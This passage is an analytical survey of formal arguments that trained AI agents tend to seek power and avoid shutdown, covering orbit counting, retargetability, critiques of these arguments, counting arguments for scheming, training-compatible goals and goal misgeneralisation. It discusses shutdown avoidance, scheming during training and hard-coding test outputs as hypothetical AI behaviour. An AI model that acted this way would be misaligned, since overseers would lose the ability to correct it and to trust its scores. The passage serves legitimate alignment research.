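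Which states have more power depends on the distribution over reward functions. For example, if every reward function in the distribution rewards only the off state, that state has the most power. To compare states without choosing one distribution, the paper considers the orbit of a reward function, which is the set of all reward functions formed by rearranging its entries among the states.

Suppose the four final states have the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Six of the 24 possible arrangements give the 4 to off. Shutdown is best in these six, a quarter of the total, and survival is best in the other 18. If the starting state's reward is rearranged too, there are 120 arrangements, but shutdown is still best in a quarter of them.

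The general proof pairs each arrangement in which shutdown is strictly best with one in which A is strictly best, by swapping the rewards of off and A. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many arrangements favour survival as favour shutdown. In the paper, "most" means only that, within every orbit, at least as many members are strictly for the claim as strictly against it.

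Ties count for neither side. If three of the final states have a reward of 1 and the fourth has 0, the orbit has four members. Survival is strictly better in the one where the off state has reward 0, and survival and shutdown tie in the other three. The claim that "most" members favour survival therefore holds, even though shutdown is also optimal in three of the four.

Corollary 6.14 applies this idea to any state in which the agent can remain. Average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular one of these states if others are available. The same counting argument therefore implies that these policies tend to avoid A as well as off. Shutdown is special in the paper's examples because an agent can't leave it to reach anything else. In Pac-Man, for instance, immediate death leads to one "game over" state, whereas surviving keeps thousands of long-run outcomes available.

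More generally, the theorems require that some swap of states turn the smaller of two sets of options into part of the larger one. For average reward, only the long-run outcomes have to match, but for an arbitrary discount factor, the steps leading to them have to match too, which is much harder to satisfy.

The count can depend on these steps. Suppose the agent has to pass through a hallway before it reaches A, B or C, but shutdown takes effect at once. With discounting, shutdown is best when

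r(off) > (1−γ) r(hallway) + γ × (the largest of the rewards for A, B and C).

If all the rewards are independent uniform draws from 0 to 1, this has probability (2−γ)/4. The probability falls from just under ½ for a very impatient agent to just over ¼ for a very patient one. At every γ strictly between 0 and 1, the set of reward functions for which this holds and the set for which it fails both contain open sets.

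Seeking power isn't always more likely to be optimal either. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to a state with power ¾ and the other to a state with power ⅔, yet the first is optimal with probability only ⅓. The first route can reach any of three final states, but the second reaches two of them sooner, so the first is optimal only when the third state is best.

### From a count to a probability

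An orbit count gives a probability if rearranging the states leaves the distribution over rewards unchanged. The distribution's orbit then has only one member, so the inequality must hold for the distribution itself. In the standard case, each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. If that distribution is continuous, each of the four final states is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is optimal with probability ¼. With 999 alternatives instead of three, the probability is 0.1%, and it stays above zero for any finite number of states.

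Other distributions give very different answers for the same four buttons:

| How the rewards arise | Probability that shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| Independent draws from one continuous distribution | 25% |
| Off is fixed at 0, the others are independent and symmetric around 0 | 12.5% |
| Off is fixed at 0, the others are always positive | 0% |
| Off is normal with mean 5, the others are normal with mean 0, all independent with standard deviation 1 | Over 99.9% |

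The middle rows matter because many training environments end when the agent dies, with no further reward. In these environments, whether survival is optimal depends on whether the rewards for continuing are positive.

The last row is consistent with the theorem. The orbit of this distribution has five members, one for each state that could have the high mean, including the starting state. If A, B or C has it, survival is almost certainly best. If the starting state has it, survival is best with probability ¾, because the four final states are then equivalent. Survival is therefore probably best under four of the five members, but an agent whose reward is drawn from the fifth, where the shutdown state has the high mean, will almost certainly prefer shutdown.

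Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "most" gives every orbit member equal weight, and that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In their discussion section, they add that designers usually try to choose good reward functions, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

Turner goes further in his dissertation, where he takes the theorems to suggest that an intelligent agent would "very probably" resist correction. The theorems don't support this claim about probability without a separate argument that the agents people build will have goals spread fairly evenly over the orbits.

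### Agents that don't optimise

The orbit count doesn't require optimal agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies any procedure that uses a parameter, such as a reward function, to select an outcome. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favours the first set, rearranging the parameter can make it favour the second. At least as many arrangements of the parameter then favour the second set as the first.

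In the example, a Pac-Man agent can be killed by a ghost, get an apple or get a cherry. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The table compares the probability of getting a fruit with the probability of death under several decision rules. The Boltzmann rule chooses each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, and the satisficing rule picks at random among outcomes with utility of at least 3.

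| Rule | Fruit more likely | Death more likely | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficing | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Random outcome | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Turner and Tadepalli prove a similar pattern for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. They also answer the earlier paper's open question of whether more options produce a stronger tendency. If one set contains n suitable copies of another, at least n times as many arrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. When shutdown is compared with three other final states, the ratio is at least three to one, which matches the direct count.

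This result also teaches us less because it holds for so many kinds of agent. An agent that seeks the *worst* outcome avoids the ghost in four of six arrangements, as does one that seeks the best, and an agent that ignores its utilities gets a fruit two thirds of the time. They tend to avoid the ghost because there are two fruits and only one ghost. If we described the game as having one fruit and two kinds of death, they would die in most cases.

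The result also depends on which rewards we rearrange. Turner and Tadepalli consider a case in the game *Montezuma's Revenge* where the agent has five actions at the start and will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If the agent chooses by a reward assigned to each action, four fifths of the arrangements with distinct rewards favour some other action, and the agent dies. If we instead rearrange rewards among the outcomes it can reach, most arrangements favour survival, so it should climb down. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over outcomes as both more worrying and more useful than retargetability over actions.

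They speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the rewards can't direct it to a goal outside that room. Go-Explore, a later method, can reach much more of the game, so changing the rewards can change where its agent ends up. The paper raises in a footnote the separate question of whether a trained agent's own goals follow its reward function.

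Retargetability doesn't make survival generic. Under the Boltzmann rule, for example, probabilities vary continuously with utilities, so if death is more likely than fruit for one set of utilities, it is also more likely for all utilities close enough to those.

### Is shutdown avoidance dangerous?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems don't support the conclusion people usually draw from them. He first separates two claims within instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with many different goals will pursue the same means. One claim is that power would help achieve many goals, and the other is that many agents will pursue it. An argument for existential catastrophe needs the stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't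 rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

The theorems concern an agent's options in a model environment. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad objects that they give no extended argument for this, and that their definition of power is compatible with an agent that wants to be in the best position to help people or save the whales. This objection seems right. Turner and colleagues say in the original paper that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. Showing that it does would require a model that contains other agents and specifies what they lose.

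#### Dreamland

Thorstad also asks what would happen if a designer replaced the single off state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. He calls this network Dreamland and suggests that its states could correspond to internal processes such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so most reward functions in each orbit favour going there.

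Suppose Dreamland in the four-button example has 97 states and the agent can stay in any of them. If rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the best of the 100 final states has a 97% chance of being in Dreamland. The chance was 25% before this change in how the model represents shutdown.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to fix. If they would see that its states are nearly the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, and the original argument for shutdown avoidance relied on that number.

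Defenders of the theorems can accept the second option and count only reward functions that value all Dreamland states equally. That brings the probability back to 25%. But these reward functions are a null set in the full space, and choosing to count only them is a substantive assumption about what agents care about. Counting the original off state as one state is the same kind of assumption, because a shut-down agent could leave the world in many different conditions, and a model could represent each as a separate final state.

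#### Helping an old lady

The third objection concerns the step from a reward function to its rearrangements. Thorstad imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, 18 make one of the crimes the best choice. The count is the same when the choice is between shutdown and three other final states, but it doesn't mean that he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of rearrangements that favor a crime without making him more dangerous.

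He concludes that we need to know how an agent acquires its values before we can say which other values it could easily have had. He expects that an intelligent agent with reasonable training would learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

The old-lady example is a convincing argument against reading the count as a probability. But the optimistic prediction is also a claim about how likely different goals are, so it needs its own evidence. As evidence, Thorstad reports that the language model GPT-4o refused to consider infecting people with tumours for research when he told it that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. This shows that the model can recognise the problem and give the right answer in conversation. Turner had already responded to this type of reassurance in his dissertation, pointing out that an AI may know what people want and still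 not act on it.

### What random desires imply

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Dmitri Gallow takes the use of a probability distribution as given and asks what follows if we select an agent's desires at random. He finds that rational choice then produces some biases, including biases towards options that leave less to chance, options that allow more choices later, and preserving one's own desires. He finds no bias towards the other items on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of convergent means, such as acquiring resources.

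A small example shows how the first bias can arise. An agent can choose outcome X, outcome Y, or a coin toss between two further outcomes. If all four utilities are independent uniform draws from 0 to 1, the coin toss has the highest expected utility with probability 7/24, or about 29%, while X and Y are each best with probability about 35%. The coin toss is best less often because averaging two utilities makes extreme values less likely, and the best of several options usually has an extreme value. If the agent can choose only between X and the coin toss, each is best half the time.

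The bias towards more choices is consistent with Turner and colleagues' results, but Gallow doubts that it leads to catastrophe. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could remove some of the agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. Preferring to have options also differs from maximizing the chance of keeping them, so an agent may keep an option open without removing everyone who could take it away.

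One could respond that the danger comes from competition over specific resources, but the model would then have to include that competition. This fits Gallow's broader point, as Thorstad presents it, that we can't derive harmful power-seeking without substantive assumptions about what the agents want.

### Counting arguments for scheming

A scheming model behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines a counting argument for expecting such models. On this argument, more goals lead to scheming than to good performance without it, because many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while a model that performs well without scheming needs a goal fairly close to what training rewards.

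We can express a simple version of this as a finite MDP. In training, the agent either complies or refuses. If it refuses, its developers modify it, and it stays in a "modified" state forever. If it complies, they deploy it, and it chooses between doing its assigned task forever and pursuing one of k other projects forever. The agent maximises its long-run reward per step. If its highest reward is for one of the projects, it complies in training and then abandons the task, so it schemes. If its highest reward is for the task, it complies throughout.

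Both preferences survive small changes in the rewards, so each type of agent corresponds to an open set of reward functions. Therefore neither scheming nor its absence is generic, in measure or in category. The same is true of the goals of real models if we can describe those goals with finitely many numbers, and if some goals that lead to scheming and some that don't would still lead to the same behaviour after a small change in those numbers.

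Counting does give an answer in the example. With independent, identically distributed continuous rewards, k/(k+1) of the agents that comply in training are schemers. That is 99% if the model has a separate state for each of 99 projects, and 50% if it combines them into one state called "something else". As with Dreamland, the answer depends on how finely we divide the alternatives.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, and we don't know that training favours the alternatives, so scheming deserves substantial probability. He estimates the probability at about 25% for advanced goal-directed models trained with fairly standard methods.

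This side should weight goals by how easily training reaches them. Suppose a model acquires some long-term goal early on, more or less by accident, and later becomes capable enough to understand its training. Many such goals would then already motivate it to score well, so training would do little to replace them with the intended goal. If goals are weighted this way, the number of goals compatible with scheming matters because training can stop at any of them.

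Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the counting argument in their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a task has 1,000 possible inputs with two possible answers each, and a network has learned the right answers for 900 inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to answer the remaining 100, and only a fraction of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ get at least 90 right. If each way were equally likely, training would almost never produce a network that did well on new inputs, but in practice it often does.

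Their best argument for a different measure is that training strongly favours some of the functions that fit its data over others, and that the favoured functions have so far generalised sensibly. They also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that could take any of a long list of values. If they are right, the probability of scheming depends little on the number of conceivable goals.

The generalisation example is strong evidence against giving equal weight to every function, but weaker evidence that training avoids schemers. A schemer would also do well on new inputs that resemble its training data, since doing well is part of its plan. The relevant measure is the share of training runs that produce a schemer. Researchers could in principle estimate this by training many models from different random starting points, but they would need a way to detect scheming that doesn't rely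 on the model's behaviour in tests it can recognise.

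## What do these results say about the goals of trained agents?

The theorems start from a reward function and describe the policies that are optimal for it. Training starts from a neural network and changes its parameters until it performs well enough. Turner and colleagues write in their introduction that they expect future work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. That step needs four premises:

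- The trained agent maximises some reward function.
- This reward function belongs to the space that the theorem covers.
- It comes from an absolutely continuous distribution over that space.
- The agent is optimal for it, or close enough to optimal.

The results depend on these premises to different degrees.

| Premise | Unique optimal policy | Unique Blackwell-optimal policy | Recovering a reward from a soft-optimal policy |
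|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises a reward | Needed | Needed | Needed, plus a known bonus or penalty |
| Right space | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Absolutely continuous distribution | Needed | Needed | Not needed, since the result covers every reward function |
| Optimal or nearly so | Nearly optimal is enough only if the gaps are large | Must hold for every γ close to 1 | Errors in the assumed behaviour become errors in the reward |

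### Does a trained agent maximise a reward function?

In a weak sense, nearly every agent optimizes some reward function. For any deterministic policy, Batra's bonus construction gives a reward function for which that policy is the unique optimum. Any policy that gives every action a positive probability is also soft-optimal for some reward function. So if we choose the reward function after seeing the whole policy, assuming that the agent optimizes it rules out almost no policies.

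The claim that an agent maximises a reward function becomes informative if we infer the function from part of the agent's behaviour and use it to predict the rest. Suppose an observer has seen what an agent does in eight of ten states, with four actions available in each. There are 16 ways to fill in the other two states, and for each of them some reward function makes the resulting policy optimal. To prefer one prediction over the others, the observer needs a further assumption about which reward functions are likely.

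Some goals don't fit the framework. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* notes that researchers still debate how far sums of rewards can capture goals in general. Suppose an agent can move freely between two states, A and B, and wants to visit A exactly once. When it is in B, the right action depends on whether it has already been to A, so no policy that depends only on the current state achieves the goal. Including a record of past visits in the state solves this, but it also changes the space of reward functions.

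The theorems apply to any agent that behaves as if it maximised a reward, whether or not its network explicitly represents that reward.

### Which space, and which distribution?

One can treat a language model as an agent in an MDP whose state is the text so far and whose actions are the possible next tokens. If texts have a maximum length, this MDP is finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, and a reward function can assign a separate reward to each.

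If a network has a trillion parameters and its goal depends smoothly on them, its possible goals fill at most a trillion dimensions of the space of reward functions. When that space has more than a trillion dimensions, the possible goals form a null set. No distribution over them is absolutely continuous in the full space, and a theorem about almost all reward functions could fail for every one of them. As with rewards built from features, we would have to prove the result again for almost all parameter settings.

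Even that may not be enough, because training changes the distribution of the parameters. Developers usually draw the initial parameters from a distribution with a density, but training can move many different initial values to the same final values. For example, a penalty that sets unneeded weights to exactly zero can give a null set positive probability.

### How close to optimal?

Suppose an agent's value from state s is within ε of the best possible, and every non-optimal action in s is worse by at least g. The agent's expected loss is then at least g times the probability that its first action is non-optimal, so that probability is at most ε/g.

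This bound is useful only if ε is smaller than the gap. In the earlier example with 200 state-action pairs, the smallest gap averaged about 0.005, while values could be as high as 100. An agent within 0.1% of that maximum has ε = 0.1. In the state with the smallest gap, the bound is then 20, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. So even if we knew the agent's goal exactly and knew that it scores very well, we might not know which action it takes in that state.

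Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that tendencies of optimal policies also appear before a learning process has fully converged. Their example is value iteration, which eventually finds an optimal policy. For value iteration on a single orbit without ties, the conjecture is easy to prove. The orbit has finitely many members, and value iteration finds the right actions for each after some number of rounds, so the largest of these numbers is enough for all of them. But that number depends on the gaps between action values, so it can be arbitrarily large for other orbits.

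Blackwell optimality also requires the agent to be sufficiently patient. Developers who train with γ = 0.99 test behaviour at one discount factor, whereas Blackwell's theorem concerns all γ above a threshold that depends on the reward. The γ in the training algorithm also need not be the one that best describes the trained agent's behaviour. An optimal policy in one environment is compatible with every γ strictly between 0 and 1, so watching the agent there doesn't show how patient it is.

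### Training with a reference model

Many developers train language models with a KL penalty for departing from a reference model. The optimum is then a soft-optimal policy, which is still unique but usually random rather than deterministic.

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the penalty has weight β = 0.1. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so it is right 99.96% of the time. If the reference model has a thousand equally likely ways to be right, the optimal policy gives each a probability of about 0.1%, so its outputs are very unpredictable even though they are almost always correct. Random outputs are therefore not evidence against a model maximising something.

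Removing the penalty doesn't make a language model deterministic either. The last step of the network is usually a softmax, which exponentiates each token's score and divides by the total. This gives every token a positive probability for any finite parameters, so training can approach a deterministic policy but not reach it.

The penalty also affects the counting arguments about shutdown. Suppose an agent chooses once between continuing and shutting down, and the two rewards are independent uniform draws from 0 to 1. Without a penalty, continuing is better half the time. If the reference policy shuts down 99% of the time and β is 0.1, continuing becomes the more likely choice only when its reward is higher by more than 0.1 × log 99, or about 0.46, which happens in about 15% of draws. If the rewards are 0.6 for shutdown and 0.3 for continuing, shutdown is more likely, and it remains more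 likely when the rewards are swapped. The proof for orbits relies on such swaps changing which option is preferred, so it fails when the reference policy gives the options different probabilities.

### Is the training reward the agent's goal?

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that we shouldn't expect trained agents to optimize for reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without getting the reward. In a note added in 2023, he limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't learn a model of the environment, such as REINFORCE and PPO.

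In REINFORCE, for example, the agent acts, and the algorithm then changes the network's parameters to make each action it took more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward that followed. The network never needs to receive the reward as an input. Training may therefore produce an agent that cares about pizza, about the place where it usually finds pizza, or about nothing we would call a goal.

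Rewards that the agent never encounters have no effect on training, as with DQN and the rewards outside the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. This can happen even when the agent makes only a single choice. If it takes an action with probability 0.001, it has about a 90% chance of never trying that action in 100 attempts. In most such runs, the action's reward has no effect on the trained policy, even if it determines the optimal policy.

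So even if designers drew the training reward at random, the agent's own goal would not be a draw from the same distribution. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that the two are still connected, because different training rewards would instil different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, their theorem could apply to the whole process that leads from training reward to behaviour, but the theorem doesn't establish that connection.

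Turner has since said he regrets the time he spent on the power-seeking theorems, and he has described both papers as irrelevant counting arguments. In his view, the theorems may be informative about an agent that plans towards an internal goal, but not about what reinforcement learning produces. He thinks a sound counting argument would have to compare volumes of parameter settings instead of numbers of functions.

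Counting behaviours can give a different result from counting the parameter settings that produce them, even in a tiny example. Suppose a network has two parameters, each drawn independently and uniformly from −1 to 1. It behaves one way if at least one parameter is positive and another way if neither is. The first is only one of two possible behaviours, but three quarters of the parameter settings produce it.

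Critics of the essay have replied that a policy can be optimal for a reward function that the network doesn't represent anywhere, and that an agent planning with a learned model of its reward does have reward as its target. Turner had also argued that an agent can't learn to seek reward early in training because it doesn't yet have a concept of reward, but critics point out that a language model has already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He accepts this and now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

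He also thinks people often cite the wrong evidence against him. For example, a model that hard-codes a test's expected outputs gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. It might do this because it wants the score, or simply because it has learned that such shortcuts work.

The essay is right that a random training reward doesn't imply a random goal. But *some* reward function may still describe a trained agent well, and the theorems require only that one does.

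### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for training without assuming that the agent adopts the training reward. A reward function is *training-compatible* if the trained agent's action in every state it visited during training is optimal for that function. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly at random from the training-compatible reward functions.

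For example, an agent trains in an environment with three states. It begins at a start state, goes left to A or right to B, and then stays there. The designers give a reward of 1 in A and 0 elsewhere, so the agent learns to go left. Later, someone puts it in a new state, the room, where it can stay or shut down. Shutting down moves it to a second new state, off, where it receives that state's reward once and the episode ends.

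#### Is the compatible set null?

With rewards attached to states, going left is optimal exactly when r(A) ≥ r(B). The rewards for the start, the room and off can be anything. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the training-compatible functions fill half of a five-dimensional cube. This set has positive measure, so a property that holds for almost all reward functions also holds for almost all of the compatible ones. The same is true whenever the trained actions are strictly optimal for at least one reward function, because those actions are then optimal for all nearby reward functions.

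The answer changes under the stricter condition that the agent's goal must *equal* the training reward in the three training states. This fixes three of the five numbers, so the remaining reward functions form a plane, which is a null set in the five-dimensional space. Krakovna and Kramar's proof rearranges only the rewards of new states, so each comparison is between reward functions in the same plane of this kind.

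Results about almost all reward functions don't automatically hold on such a plane. If the designers had given A and B the same reward, going left and going right would tie for every reward function on the plane. None of these reward functions would have a unique optimal policy, although almost every reward function in the whole space does.

Two policies tie when w·r = 0, where w is the difference between their visit distributions. If w is non-zero at some new state, this equation restricts the free rewards, so the policies tie only on a null set within the plane. If w is zero at every new state, only the training rewards matter, so the policies tie either everywhere on the plane or nowhere.

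With rewards on state-action pairs, two policies that take different actions in a new state always differ in how often they take that state's actions. So for almost every choice of the new rewards, the agent has a unique optimal action in every new state and, by the earlier argument at γ = 0, a unique Blackwell-optimal action too. If the agent can't get from training states to new ones, whether actions tie in training states depends entirely on the reward the designers chose. Such ties are common under pass-or-fail rewards.

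#### Will the agent avoid shutdown?

In the room, staying forever is better than shutting down when

r(room)/(1−γ) > r(off).

Each choice is strictly optimal on an open set of rewards within the plane, so neither staying nor shutting down is generic there. The probability of each depends on the range of the rewards. If the two new rewards are independent uniform draws and γ = 0.9, the results are:

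| Range of the new rewards | Probability that shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5% |
| −1 to 1 | 50% |
| −1 to 0 | 95% |

Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, and the table shows how much depends on this assumption. As in other environments where shutdown ends the stream of rewards, the agent's incentive to avoid shutdown depends on whether the rewards for continuing are positive.

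The theorem covers any number of new states. A state is recurrent if some policy returns to it with certainty. Suppose the agent could reach a recurrent state and collect its reward more than once in discounted terms. If shutdown is optimal, the off state must have a higher reward than that recurrent state, and swapping the two rewards makes shutdown suboptimal. Different recurrent states give different swaps, so with n such states, at least n/(n+1) of the goals in each orbit lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

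The discount factor determines which states matter. If the agent needs d steps to reach a state and then stays there, the discounted number of visits to that state is γ^(d−1)/(1−γ). For a state ten steps away, this exceeds 1 only when γ is above about 0.82.

The bound can be far above the actual probability that shutdown is optimal. With three recurrent states one step away, the bound is a quarter of goals. If the rewards are independent uniform draws from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9, the actual probability is about 1 in 4,000, because the agent collects the reward for off only once. When the agent could remain in off and collect its reward forever, the probability was exactly one quarter.

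#### A gap in the swap

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to any training state. They also say that rearranging the rewards of new states always gives another training-compatible reward function, but that isn't guaranteed if the agent can go from a training state to a new one.

Suppose the start had a third action, never tried in training, that led to the room. Let the rewards be 1 for A, 0.1 for the room, 5 for off and 0 for the other two states, with γ = 0.9. Reaching A is worth 10, while entering the room and then shutting down is worth 4.6, so the trained action, going left, is optimal. If we swap the rewards of the room and off, reaching the room is worth 50. Going left is then no longer optimal, so the new reward function isn't compatible with training. The proof works if the agent can't move between the training states and the new situation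 in either direction, for example because the new situation is a separate level of a game.

#### Does training draw a goal at random?

Krakovna and Kramar list the random draw among the simplifying assumptions they would like others to relax. Turner objects that experiments already provide evidence against it. In one experiment, developers trained a network to guide a mouse through mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse tended to go towards the top right, but sometimes went to the cheese.

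A goal chosen at random from those compatible with training would rarely produce this behaviour. If a new maze has 100 squares with independent rewards from the same continuous distribution, and a patient mouse can stop anywhere, each square has a 1% chance of being its favourite. Turner instead proposes that networks pick up motivations connected with whatever accompanied reward in training. He says he predicted the behaviour on this basis before seeing it.

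Krakovna has agreed that the compatible set doesn't predict how a network generalises. She replies that one can still predict a tendency to seek power, because power would also help an agent with the kinds of motivation that Turner describes. This may be true, but it no longer follows from the theorem. The share n/(n+1) comes from treating the new states symmetrically, whereas a mouse that favours the top right treats them very differently from one another.

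The theorem also implies little about language models if the state is the whole text so far. The text grows with every token, so the model never returns to an earlier state, and before the episode ends there are no recurrent states to swap with. Krakovna has said that the result wasn't meant for language models.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise separates the claim that power is useful for many goals from predictions about what agents will do. It accepts that the claim has some truth but argues that its predictive value is limited, though greater for agents that have an opportunity to gain absolute or near-absolute power.

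### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022), whose experiment Krakovna and Kramar use as their example, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though it received correct rewards in training.

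Suppose the agent's reward is c for reaching the coin plus e for reaching the end. In the training levels these two events always coincide, so every policy's value depends only on the sum c + e. Each policy therefore has the same value under the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) in every training level. No amount of data from those levels can distinguish these weights, whether actions, probabilities or exact returns. In a level with the coin elsewhere, the first weights favour getting the coin, the second favour running to the end, and the third favour getting the coin while avoiding the end.

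A few unusual levels would distinguish these goals in principle but might have little effect on training. If the coin is elsewhere in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the end and misses those coins still gets 99% of the possible reward, so it is nearly optimal for the intended goal even though it doesn't have that goal.

The test in the new levels doesn't identify a single goal either. The agent may value reaching the end of the level, or it may have learned to keep moving right. A level that ends on the left would distinguish these two explanations, but others would remain.

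Thorstad describes two more cases. An agent that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests in an environment with many keys. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and then cut down whole forests in new environments. The second agent may have kept the same goal, a reward for each tree it cut, and failed to adjust its plan when trees were scarce. If so, an observer who assumed that it planned optimally would mistake a planning error for a new goal.

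### What can we recover from a language model?

Training with a KL penalty makes the optimum random, and this randomness carries information about the reward. If π₀ is the reference model and π the optimal one, the formula for a soft-optimal policy gives the reward of a complete answer y as

R(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant that depends on the prompt.

Suppose training raises the probability of one answer from 10% to 40% and leaves another at 20%. The difference between their rewards is then β log 4, or about 1.39β. An observer without the reference model might assume it was uniform, compare 40% with 20%, and get only 0.69β. Because the constant can differ between prompts, an observer can't use these probabilities to compare the rewards of answers to different prompts.

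Developers often divide the network's scores by a "temperature" before the softmax, which also affects what an observer would infer about the rewards. In the earlier example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the soft-optimal policy chooses the better option 73% of the time. Sampling at temperature 0.5 raises this to 88%. An observer who doesn't know about the lower temperature would infer a reward difference of 0.2 instead of 0.1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its most likely answer, so the observer learns only which reward is higher.

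The formula gives a reward even if training stopped long before the optimum or the model has no stable goal. In those cases, the reward describes how training changed the probabilities. To support a claim about a goal, the recovered reward would have to predict something new, such as the model's behaviour on other kinds of prompt.

Skalse and Abate distinguish between using inverse reinforcement learning to imitate an agent and using it to understand what the agent wants. The inferred reward needs to match the agent's real preferences only for the second use. For imitation, it is enough that the reward helps reproduce the behaviour. They also report experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate model reduced them.

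### Varied environments

Attributing a single goal to a model based on its behaviour in one type of situation is therefore risky. It would be better to describe the goals that remain possible and identify which of them would lead to different behaviour in other situations.

More varied environments reduce that set. Thorstad argues that misgeneralisation becomes less likely and less extreme as systems grow more capable and train on a broader range of situations. He also argues that the known examples mostly involve very simple systems. The identifiability results support part of this argument, because two suitably different environments can determine a soft-optimal agent's reward up to a constant. Adding more CoinRun levels leaves c and e undetermined if the coin is always at the end.

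An agent's behavior can show which of two goals it has only in environments where those goals favor different actions. The goals "complete the task" and "get the grader to accept the result" coincide whenever the grader is right, so even a million varied tasks with perfect grading can't distinguish them. If the grader is wrong about one task in a thousand, an agent with either goal still scores at least 99.9% on the other, and ordinary performance figures would hardly show the difference. Turner's choice between pizza without reward and reward without pizza separates the two goals directly.
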